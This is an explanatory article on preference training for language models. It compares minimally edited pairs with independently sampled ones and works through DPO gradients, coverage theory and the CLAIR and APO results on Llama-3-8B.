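# What models learn from minimally edited versions of their own outputs

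## Preference pairs, edits and the training signal

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons. Each training item consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Developers typically apply it after the model has learned from a very large body of text and then from example answers. It is appealing partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one themselves. In the standard setup, the model writes the two answers separately. Some researchers instead take a single answer from the model, repair only the faulty part, and train on the original and edited versions as a pair.

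Suppose a user asks a model what the capital of Australia is, and the model replies, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, not Melbourne." An editor, who could be a person, a program or another model, changes only the word "Sydney" to "Canberra". The original reply and the corrected copy form an edited pair, with the original as the rejected answer and the copy as the preferred one. An independent pair needs no editor. The model is asked the same question again and might reply, "Canberra is Australia's capital city." A judge then ranks the correct reply above the original.

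D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, write the two recipes side by side. With $M$ for the model, $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred ("winning") answer and $y_l$ for the rejected ("losing") one, the edited pair is

$$y_l = M(x), \qquad y_w = \text{Reviser}(x, y_l)$$

and the independent pair is

$$y_1, y_2 = M(x), M(x), \qquad y_w, y_l = \text{Judge}(x, y_1, y_2).$$

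The reviser builds the preferred answer out of the rejected one. The judge can only pick from what the model happened to produce.

### Token probabilities and the reference model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

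$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with. Researchers call the model the policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers, and they write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training changes.

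The simplest way to change the probabilities a model assigns to text is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate a given answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. It raises the probability of that answer by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. SFT uses only good answers, so someone who has corrected a model's output can train on the corrected version and discard the original.

Preference training usually starts from a model that has been through SFT, and keeps a frozen copy of it. This copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which one can measure how far the policy has moved. A common measure of the gap between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

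$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and large when $P$ often produces texts to which $Q$ gives very little probability.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

The older way of training on preferences has two steps. Developers first fit a separate reward model that scores answers, then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high scores, with a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can learn from the pairs directly. The best policy under the older objective has a known form: the reference probability of an answer, times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log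 of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term for the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice between two options, makes the chance that a judge prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so the prompt term drops out. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), here for a single pair:

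$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) \big)$$

where, for either answer $y$,

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. The answer's implicit reward, $\hat{r}_\theta(x,y)$, is positive if the answer has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less probable. The loss shrinks as the gap between the preferred answer's implicit reward and the rejected one's grows. Because the loss depends only on this gap, the preferred answer can become less probable even as the loss shrinks.

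Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta$ being the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \big[ g_w - g_l \big]$$

Here $g_w$ is the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, and $g_l$ is the gradient of the rejected answer's. The square bracket sets the direction of the step, up for the preferred answer and down for the rejected one. The factor in front scales the step and is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, approaching zero as they rank it correctly by a wider margin. At the first step, the policy and reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is $\beta/2$ for every pair, however probable its answers are. Any difference between edited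 and independent pairs at that step therefore comes from the bracket.

### What cancels when one word changes

The original derivation of DPO treats an answer as one indivisible action. The arithmetic is nevertheless a sum over tokens, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that one can read the loss as giving each token an implicit reward of its own. Written out by token, the bracket becomes

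$$\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}).$$

The Australian sentence has ten tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. The table gives the probability of each token in its own sentence. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Position | Token | Probability in the rejected answer | Probability in the preferred answer | Direct effect of the update |
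|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The capital of Australia is | same in both | same in both | none |
| 6 | Sydney / Canberra | 0.60 | 0.30 | "Canberra" up, "Sydney" down |
| 7 | , | 0.30 | 0.25 | up after "Canberra", down after "Sydney" |
| 8 | not | 0.20 | 0.30 | up after "Canberra", down after "Sydney" |
| 9 | Melbourne | 0.50 | 0.05 | up after "Canberra", down after "Sydney" |
| 10 | . | 0.95 | 0.95 | almost none |

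For the first five positions, both sums contain the same token after the same text. These identical terms have opposite signs and cancel exactly, as *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out in its own token-by-token derivation. The prompt term cancelled in the same way in the derivation of DPO, so the shared opening in effect becomes part of the prompt. *TAB-PO* also notes that if the model was unsure of a word in the opening, the pair does not directly train it on that word. Training can still change the model's predictions for the opening, because all positions share the same parameters and a change made for position 6 can affect earlier positions.

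At position 6 the tokens differ, but the text before them is still the same. Raising the log-probability of "Canberra" means raising its logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability, and lowering every token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Lowering the log-probability of "Sydney" means lowering its logit and raising every token's logit in the same proportions. The proportional changes cancel, so the logit for "Canberra" is pushed up by one unit, the logit for "Sydney" is pushed down by one unit, and no other token's logit is pushed directly.

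The problem starts with the comma at position 7, which follows "Sydney" in one sentence and "Canberra" in the other. The two terms are therefore gradients of different probabilities and need not cancel. The update makes a comma more likely after "Canberra" and less likely after "Sydney", even though the edit didn't change the comma. The same is true of "not" and "Melbourne".

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, use the fact that a token with probability $p$ exerts a push of total size $2(1-p)$ on the logits, so tokens the model already expects contribute almost nothing. The full stop, at 0.95, contributes 0.1 in each sentence. "Melbourne" contributes 1.0 after "Sydney, not" and 1.9 after "Canberra, not". Across both sentences, the four unchanged tokens after the edit exert a total push of 9.0, compared with 2 for the edited word. The 9.0 is an upper limit of sorts, because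 the upward and downward pushes largely offset each other in the parameters if the network represents the two contexts in much the same way. This probably happens for a comma, but it isn't guaranteed, and the remaining push grows with the length of the text after the edit. Fodeh and colleagues call this problem gradient dilution.

The position of an edit therefore matters as well as its size. If the error were in the last word of the sentence, eight of the ten tokens would cancel, leaving only the edited word and the full stop. No tokens would cancel if the error were in the first word.

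In the independent pair, "Canberra is Australia's capital city" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney, not Melbourne", the answers differ from the first token, so no terms cancel. If both had begun with "The capital", the terms for those two tokens would cancel. The update lowers the probability of opening with "The" and following it with "capital", as well as the probability of the wrong city, and raises the probability of the preferred answer's different phrasing. SFT on the corrected sentence has no rejected answer to subtract, so it raises the probability of all ten tokens, including the nine that the model wrote itself.

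Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an answer made it good or bad, so that training changes those parts. DPO receives one label for the whole pair. Dutulescu and colleagues observe that every token of the rejected answer then adds to the negative signal, including correct facts and sound arithmetic. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' main argument for edited pairs is that credit assignment is easier when the two answers differ in fewer irrelevant ways.

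The argument holds for any single pair but is weaker over a whole dataset. When both answers come from the same model, phrasing that doesn't affect the judge's choice appears on the preferred side about as often as on the rejected side, so its effect averages out over many pairs. But an editor's habits, such as a preference for long sentences, always appear on the same side, so every pair reinforces them.

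### On-policy and off-policy text

Text is on-policy if the policy produced it, and off-policy if it came from somewhere else. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly means text from the model as it is at that moment in training. Work on preferences uses the term more loosely, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions* explain, for text from the model as it was just before preference training. An even looser approach is to consider how probable a text is under the policy, whoever wrote it, since a human's correction might well be something the model could have said. The difference between the text a model trains on and the text it produces by itself is called distribution shift.

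By this standard an edited pair is half on-policy, because the model wrote the rejected answer but not the preferred one, even if most of the preferred answer's words are the model's. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, identify this as the important difference from the usual setup, where both answers are independent draws from the reference model. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) have a language model repair the policy's faulty answers. When an answer is already good, they keep it as the preferred text and ask for a slightly worse copy to reject. In that case the policy's own answer is the preferred one, and the policy learns to avoid a mistake that it did not make on that occasion.

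### Three questions about an edited pair

In the example, the edited sentence is 16 times less probable under the policy than the original. The change of city accounts for a factor of 2, and the words after it for a factor of 8, almost all of it due to "Melbourne", because "Sydney" is the more likely word after "Canberra, not". *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) measures this kind of distance as the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model.

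The usual measure of an edit's size is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, in tokens or characters, that turns one text into the other. A larger edit can produce a more probable sentence than a smaller one. Suppose the editor had also changed "Melbourne" to "Sydney", to give "The capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney", and the model gives that last word a probability of 0.80. The edit would then be twice as large, and the edited sentence would be exactly as probable as the original. Real revisions also rarely change only what is wrong. In a sample pair that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print, the reviser corrects a miscount of Parisian restaurants and also adds a remark about the city's fame for food.

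The loss in ordinary DPO covers both answers from the first difference to the end, and the loss in SFT covers the whole corrected text, but both can be changed. Lai and colleagues give the changed tokens of the rejected answer more weight and the shared ones less, while Dutulescu and colleagues set the weights by checking whether penalising a token would work against the preferred answer. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) includes a version of the DPO loss that compares only the original span with its replacement, given the text before them. Applied to the Australian sentence, that loss would stop after position 6 and leave out the comma, "not" and "Melbourne".

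## Independent samples from the model being trained

The usual alternative to editing is on-policy DPO, also known as online or iterative DPO, which collects pairs of independently sampled answers in rounds. In each round, a developer samples several answers to each prompt from the current policy and scores them with a judge, often a reward model. The highest-scoring answer is labeled preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected. The developer then trains the policy on these pairs with DPO and uses the updated policy to generate answers for the next round.

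Sampling both answers independently from the model being trained has several advantages. Both are answers the model actually produces, and the rejected ones contain its current mistakes rather than those from earlier rounds of training. The method also keeps an editor's habits out of the data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use independently sampled pairs as the baseline in their Llama 3 experiment. A developer with many samples can pick two that are similar, which recovers some of the advantage that edits have in credit assignment.

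The main drawback is that the judge has to be available throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise, sampling one batch from the policy before training and mixing it with existing data. Those samples are on-policy at the first step but become off-policy as the model trains.

### When fresh samples help

In 2024, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues asked when this staleness matters in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Their clearest test used language models with artificial rewards based on length. In one version, shorter answers always scored higher, so the ideal answer was an empty one, which the starting model was unlikely to write. In another, the ideal answer was of average length for the dataset, which the starting model often produced anyway. They varied staleness by collecting 64 to 256 answers at a time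 while always training on 64 per step.

When the goal was the shortest possible answer, models trained on smaller, fresher batches learned faster and ended with shorter answers, but when the goal was average length, freshness made almost no difference. Similarly, on-policy DPO beat DPO with fixed pairs when the best answers were far from what the model usually wrote, and otherwise the two performed about equally.

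Tajwar and colleagues also found that when they trained a small Pythia model with DPO on one dataset, the preferred answers became less probable along with the rejected ones, an effect known as likelihood displacement. When they trained a larger Mistral model on pairs written by different models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the preferred answers became more probable. They suspect that the second dataset worked better because its paired answers differed more in meaning, although the two experiments also used different models. If they are right, likelihood displacement may be a problem for edited pairs, because an edited copy is very similar to the original.

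### Coverage

Those experiments came without a statistical guarantee. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove one for a simplified kind of policy. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features $\phi(x,y)$, and the policy reweights the reference model according to those features:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

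The target policy $\pi^*$, with weights $\theta^*$, is the best policy under the KL-penalised objective from which DPO comes. Coverage measures whether the answers a model samples vary in the ways that matter for finding this target. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features when $\pi$ writes the answers. The coverage constant is the smallest $C$ for which

$$u^\top V(\pi^*)\, u \;\le\; C \, u^\top V(\pi)\, u \quad \text{for every direction } u,$$

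so a large $C$ means poor coverage.

Suppose the only feature that matters is whether a summary gives a date. The target policy includes a date in 50% of its summaries and the current policy in 1%. A yes-or-no feature with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for the target and 0.0099 for the current policy, so $C$ is about 25. Two summaries from the target policy differ on this feature half the time, but two from the current policy differ only about 2% of the time, so about 98% of comparisons between the current policy's summaries carry no information about dates.

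Let $r$ be the distance between the current weights and $\theta^*$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. Kim and colleagues show that one round of DPO on $n$ fresh comparisons reduces the squared distance to roughly a constant times $C(r)/n$, if $n$ is large enough. The new policy is closer to the target, so its coverage is better and the next $n$ comparisons are more informative. With a fixed dataset, coverage does not improve.

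If the policy starts within distance $R$ of the target and has to end within $\varepsilon$ of it, the number of comparisons needed grows, up to constants and logarithmic factors, like

$$\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ with fixed data,} \qquad \max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big) \;\text{ with fresh data.}$$

With $C(R)$ at 10,000, $R$ at 5 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, this gives a million comparisons for fixed data and about 39,000 for fresh data. The first figure is a worst case that assumes the least helpful starting policy possible. The proof also assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that features stay fixed during training, though a real network's features change. The proof therefore explains why fresh samples can help so much, but not how much they will help a particular model.

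Kim and colleagues then tried both methods on TL;DR, which involves summarising Reddit posts. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model ranked two summaries of each post. The on-policy run had five rounds, each with new summaries. The comparison run made five passes over the first round's summaries, so the runs differed only in how fresh their data was. They repeated the experiment five times, and GPT-5 mini judged the results against the starting model. The on-policy runs made large gains in win rate, while the runs on fixed data levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

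A second experiment compared the two methods on general chat. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began with a length-corrected win rate of 31.97% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.26%, while three on-policy rounds raised it to 39.83%, then 43.16%, then 45.44%. Off-policy training therefore achieved about two thirds of the final on-policy gain without refreshing the data. The two methods scored similarly on six tests of general ability, with off-policy training slightly higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods (57.16 against 55.54).

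An editor could also revise new samples in every round, and the rejected response in each pair would then be just as fresh, so none of this is an argument against editing itself.

Fresh samples also help a weak model less. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared one round of DPO on a model's own samples with one round on answers from an existing dataset, using the same judge to label both. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3 gained 9.45 points from its own samples and 3.14 from the dataset. Zephyr, a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, gained 5.58 from its own samples and 12.65 from the dataset. Phi-2, which is smaller than Zephyr, lost 1.60 points from training on its own samples.

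The order of training mattered for Zephyr. It scored 20.77% after a first round on the dataset. A second round on its own samples raised this to 33.28%, while a second round on the dataset raised it only to 23.77%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse answers, from any source, and benefits from its own samples later. This fits the coverage analysis, in which the first batch must contain about $C(R)$ comparisons before either method learns much, and a weak model probably starts with a large $C(R)$.

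### Crossing the sources of the two answers

In the comparisons so far, both answers in a pair came from the same kind of source, but in an edited pair the policy usually writes only the rejected answer. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy answers, first in a toy model and then on mathematics problems.

The toy model is a three-layer network that receives one of four prompts and assigns a probability to each of ten answers. Four answers are preferred, four are rejected, and two never appear in the training pairs. A starting probability of 0.12 represents an on-policy answer, and 0.02 represents an off-policy one. During DPO training, the preferred answers first become more probable, then less so as probability shifts to the two unseen answers. When preferred and rejected answers both started at 0.12, the best answer peaked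 at a probability of about 0.6 and little probability shifted to the unseen answers. Yan and colleagues found this the mildest of the four cases. An edited pair corresponds to a preferred answer that starts at 0.02 and a rejected one that starts at 0.12.

Their explanation starts from the slope of the DPO loss with respect to each answer's probability. Writing $\pi^+$ for the probability of the preferred answer and $\pi^-$ for that of the rejected one,

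$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^-} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the slope of the loss with respect to that probability grows without limit, and the slope with respect to the preferred answer's probability shrinks to zero. Training then keeps suppressing the rejected answer but no longer promotes the preferred one. An on-policy rejected answer starts with a higher probability, so it takes longer to reach this point.

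This account has two weaknesses. Training doesn't adjust probabilities directly, and according to a derivation in the same paper's appendix, both answers push the logits of single tokens by similar amounts. The account also implies that the layout of an edited pair should be fairly safe, because its rejected answer is on-policy, but the experiments with real models don't support this.

For these, Yan and colleagues used Baichuan2, a series of Chinese-English models, in sizes of 13 and 33 billion parameters. The model wrote eight solutions to each training problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst with access to the official solution. The researchers dropped problems whose samples were all good or all bad, which left 5,826 pairs. The off-policy preferred answers were the official solutions, and the off-policy rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B,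 a weaker model. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on 2,000 MATH problems and on 1,072 from SuperCLUE-Math, which was not used in training. The table gives the percentage of answers with full marks, which required a correct result and correct reasoning.

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 25.7 | 79.5 | 6.0 | 46.3 |
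| Baichuan sample | Baichuan sample | 29.9 | 80.2 | 7.9 | 52.8 |
| Official solution | Baichuan sample | 29.2 | 72.2 | 4.8 | 47.9 |
| Baichuan sample | Qwen sample | 28.2 | 74.8 | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| Official solution | Qwen sample | 28.6 | 80.2 | 3.2 | 39.5 |

Training on pairs of Baichuan samples gave the best or joint-best result in every column. The 33B model was also trained to prefer the official solution to its own sample, which is the layout of an edited pair. It then solved only 14 fewer problems out of 2,000 on MATH than with the best method, but its SuperCLUE-Math score fell by 7.3 points. It had improved on problems like the ones it trained on and got worse at others.

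Yan and colleagues conclude that any off-policy text in the pairs weakens DPO. That seems too strong for the 33B model, which did well on both tests when neither answer in a pair was its own. The 13B results support the conclusion better, but the Baichuan samples in the 13B model's training data came from the 33B model. The researchers argue that the two models produce similar text because they share their earlier training data. But the 13B model was still learning from a stronger model's outputs, which may account for part of its gain.

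### Why an edit may fare better

An official solution is much further from the policy's own writing than an edit normally is. Before training, the 33B model assigned its own rejected samples an average log-probability of −0.35 per token and the official solutions −1.43, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.70 and 0.24. Over 100 tokens, this gap makes the official text about $10^{47}$ times less probable than the model's own. By comparison, the edited sentence in the example about the capital of Australia was 16 times less probable than the original.

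The official solution also shares little with the sample except the problem, so few terms in the gradient cancel. Each pair trains the model to write like the dataset as well as to get the answer right. The log-probabilities after training suggest that much of what the model learned was style. The official solutions' log-probability rose from −1.43 to −1.27 per token, but accuracy on SuperCLUE-Math fell. When both answers were the model's own, neither log-probability changed by more than 0.004, and accuracy improved on both tests.

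An editor who changes only one wrong step avoids most of this. If the wrong step comes early, though, every later line may have to change, and the revision starts to resemble an official solution. Yan and colleagues didn't include edited answers in their experiment, so it can't show how much of an answer can be changed before the harm begins.

### Faults that every sample shares

If every sample names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the judge will prefer the best-written one, and no ranking of those samples will directly raise the probability of "Canberra". If the model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts, the chance that eight samples include a correct answer is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%. An editor can make a useful pair from any of the eight.

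Yan and colleagues ran into this difficulty twice. The problems they dropped included those on which all eight samples were bad, where the model had the most to learn. The 13B model also wrote too few good solutions to supply its own preferred answers, which is one reason they used the larger model's.

The limit is less strict for faults that come in degrees, such as excess length, than for wrong facts, which often have no intermediate versions. In the length experiments of Tajwar and colleagues, the starting model was unlikely to write the ideal answer, but some of its samples were always shorter than others. The judge could prefer those, and the next round then started from a model that wrote shorter answers.

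In their simplified setting, Kim and colleagues address this by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed before training to vary in directions where the policy's samples might vary little. The number of comparisons then no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage, and two rounds are enough. Their proof doesn't cover edits, but an edit can also provide this missing variation by changing a feature of the sample that the policy rarely varies.

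## Llama 3 answers revised by a stronger model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made the most direct comparison of edited and independent pairs in an experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that was one of the strongest open models of early 2024. They first released their work in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025. They call their editing method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).

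### Four datasets from the same prompts

The researchers took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that covers a wide range of subjects, and built four sets of pairs from them:

- Revisions: Llama answers each prompt once and GPT-4-turbo revises the answer. The revision is always the preferred one.
- Own samples: Llama answers each prompt twice and GPT-4-turbo picks the better answer.
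- Other models: both answers and the verdict come ready-made from UltraFeedback. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers.
- Stronger Preferred: Llama answers once, and GPT-4-turbo answers the same prompt from scratch. GPT-4-turbo's answer is always the preferred one.

The instructions for revising cast GPT-4-turbo as a teacher with a student's answer. It has to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible, and copy whatever needs no correction. The instructions for judging name the same three qualities. The researchers discarded badly formatted output, along with revisions that changed an answer's length too much. This left about 29,000 pairs in each set except the own samples, which kept 32,000. (The revision dataset that Contextual AI, the company behind much of the work, put online has "32k" in its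 name but holds 29,100 pairs.)

Stronger Preferred is a control. If revisions beat Llama's own judged samples, the reason might be that each pair has a small, well-aimed difference, or only that Llama learned from a better writer, GPT-4-turbo. In Stronger Preferred, GPT-4-turbo also writes every preferred answer and Llama every rejected one, but the two answers are written independently. If revisions beat this control too, a stronger author can't be the whole explanation.

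The control doesn't isolate the size of the edit, though. An answer that GPT-4-turbo writes from scratch differs more from Llama's answer than a revision does, and Llama probably also assigns it a lower probability, because a revision keeps some of Llama's wording. Either difference could explain the worse results.

### Losses with an anchor

DPO only widens the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, so it doesn't control whether the preferred answer becomes more or less probable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that which is better depends on how good the preferred answer is compared with what the model already writes. If the preferred answers deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's usual answers 9, making the preferred answers more probable will make the model worse.

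Their alternative is anchored preference optimization (APO), a family of losses that also control which way each answer's probability moves. Writing $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, the two main versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\hat r_w) - \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l).$$

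APO-zero raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, each relative to the reference model. It should suit preferred answers that are better than the model's own, such as GPT-4-turbo's revisions. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected answer's more. It should suit preferred answers that are worse than the model's own, which probably include most of the preferred answers from other models.

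The gradients show what each loss does to an edited pair. The slope of the function $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is 1/4 at zero and shrinks on either side. Both rewards start at zero, so at the first training step the pushes on the log-probabilities, in multiples of $\beta$, are as follows:

| Loss | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Opening shared by both |
|---|---|---|---|
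| DPO | 1/2 up | 1/2 down | none |
| APO-zero | 1/4 up | 1/4 down | none |
| APO-down | none | 1/4 down | 1/4 down |

The first updates of DPO and APO-zero therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size. The first APO-down update lowers the probability of the rejected answer, including any opening that the editor left unchanged, and does not use the preferred answer.

DPO and APO-zero behave differently later in training. Suppose the preferred answer's reward has fallen to −1 and the rejected one's to −3. DPO applies the same weight to both answers, about 0.12, so the pushes on the shared opening still cancel and nothing stops the preferred answer's likelihood from falling further. APO-zero pushes the preferred answer up with a weight of 0.20 and the rejected one down with a weight of only 0.05. The shared opening gets a net upward push of 0.15, which counteracts likelihood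 displacement, and the update starts to resemble SFT on the preferred answer.

### Results by dataset and loss

The researchers trained Llama on each dataset with DPO, both APO losses, SFT on the preferred answers alone, and KTO-pair. KTO-pair resembles APO-zero but uses the model's current KL divergence from the reference model as its anchor instead of zero. Each run used $\beta = 0.1$, made 18 passes over the data, and saved a checkpoint after every pass.

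The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions taken from 16 existing benchmarks, all with known answers. GPT-3.5-turbo checks whether a model's reply matches the known answer. The June 2024 version has 988 questions, and Llama scored 41.45% on it before the extra training. The table gives the change in percentage points for the best of the 18 checkpoints, with the average over all 18 in brackets.

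| Loss | Revisions | Own samples | Other models | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.55 (−1.68) | +4.00 (+0.56) | +1.10 (−0.74) | −5.00 (−6.94) |
| APO-zero | +7.65 (+2.93) | +4.65 (+0.02) | +0.80 (−1.99) | −1.70 (−2.72) |
| APO-down | −1.05 (−5.22) | +3.65 (+1.60) | +2.70 (+0.64) | −6.50 (−12.51) |
| KTO-pair | +2.15 (+0.79) | +2.45 (−0.51) | −1.00 (−2.89) | −1.20 (−5.21) |
| SFT | +0.95 (−1.63) | +0.65 (−0.91) | −1.95 (−1.63) | +2.45 (+0.49) |

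(The SFT entry for other models must contain an error, since a best score can't be lower than the average.)

Training on the revisions with APO-zero gave the largest gain, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. With plain DPO, the standard loss, the revisions added only 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 for Llama's own judged samples.

The choice of loss mattered much less when the data were Llama's own samples, where the best results with DPO, APO-zero and APO-down were all within a point of each other. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the answers. The better of two Llama samples is only slightly better than an average Llama answer, so it makes little difference whether training raises or lowers its probability. A GPT-4-turbo revision may be much better than anything Llama usually writes, so lowering its probability harms the model.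 Consistent with this, APO-down made the model worse by more than 5 points on average when the data were revisions.

To see why DPO did poorly, the researchers tracked the implicit rewards on 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. DPO behaved like APO-zero in the first steps and then, for the rest of training, like APO-down, the loss that suits revisions worst. On these pairs, Llama still assigned higher probability to its original answers than to the revisions after training, even though the revisions had higher rewards.

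The Stronger Preferred control did badly with every loss that used the rejected answers. With APO-zero, its best checkpoint scored 9.35 points below the best one for revisions. But with SFT, where Llama only imitated the preferred answers, those GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch produced a larger gain than its revisions (+2.45 against +0.95). This makes sense, since a reviser has to work with Llama's draft. The revisions' advantage must therefore come from being paired with the original answers, because the revisions themselves were, if anything, less useful to imitate.

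### A second set of questions and a second benchmark

MixEval-Hard also has a version from August 2024 with different questions, on which Llama started at 40.5%. The same training runs gave these changes:

| Loss | Revisions | Own samples | Other models | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +5.05 (+2.77) | +5.20 (+2.71) | +4.30 (+2.85) | −3.10 (−4.40) |
| APO-zero | +5.95 (+4.39) | +5.35 (+2.19) | +4.65 (+1.26) | −4.85 (−12.02) |
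| APO-down | −1.20 (−3.61) | +4.25 (+3.06) | +4.80 (+3.52) | +1.65 (+0.16) |
| KTO-pair | +4.65 (+2.92) | +5.05 (+1.13) | +4.05 (+1.18) | +2.25 (+0.50) |
| SFT | +2.70 (+0.92) | +4.20 (+2.55) | +2.85 (+0.42) | +5.05 (+2.73) |

Revisions with APO-zero still score highest, but their lead over the best own-sample result shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.6. The failure of revisions under DPO almost disappears, with +5.05 for revisions and +5.20 for own samples. APO-down still does damage, so it is better evidence than the DPO result that the effect of revisions depends on the loss.

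Two entries for Stronger Preferred look odd. APO-down lowered the score by 12.51 points on average in the June version and did not lower it in the August version, while APO-zero lowered it by 2.72 and then 12.02. Swings that large between two question sets are hard to believe, and the two rows may be swapped in one of the columns, though the control looks bad whether or not they are.

The ranking changes on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses open-ended requests. The researchers tested only the two checkpoints from each run that scored best on MixEval-Hard. The length-corrected win rate rose by 7.63 points with APO-down on own samples, 6.99 with SFT on Stronger Preferred, 5.51 with APO-zero on own samples, and 5.08 with APO-zero on revisions.

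D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more because its questions have known answers. They also doubt the length correction, which can't work properly if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's. That is a reasonable objection to the SFT result, where answers grew by 1,883 characters on average, but it doesn't explain why training on the model's own samples did better than training on revisions. Answers grew by 386 characters with own samples and APO-down, less than the 520 with revisions and APO-zero. Revisions may help more with factual questions than with open-ended requests.

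### How minimal the revisions were

The researchers measured how close the two answers in each pair were using Levenshtein distance in characters and Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both answers as a percentage of those that appear in either.

| Dataset | Characters changed | Tokens in common (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 1,108 | 43.11 |
| Own samples | 1,258 | 39.06 |
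| Other models | 1,203 | 18.05 |
| Stronger Preferred | 1,607 | 24.35 |

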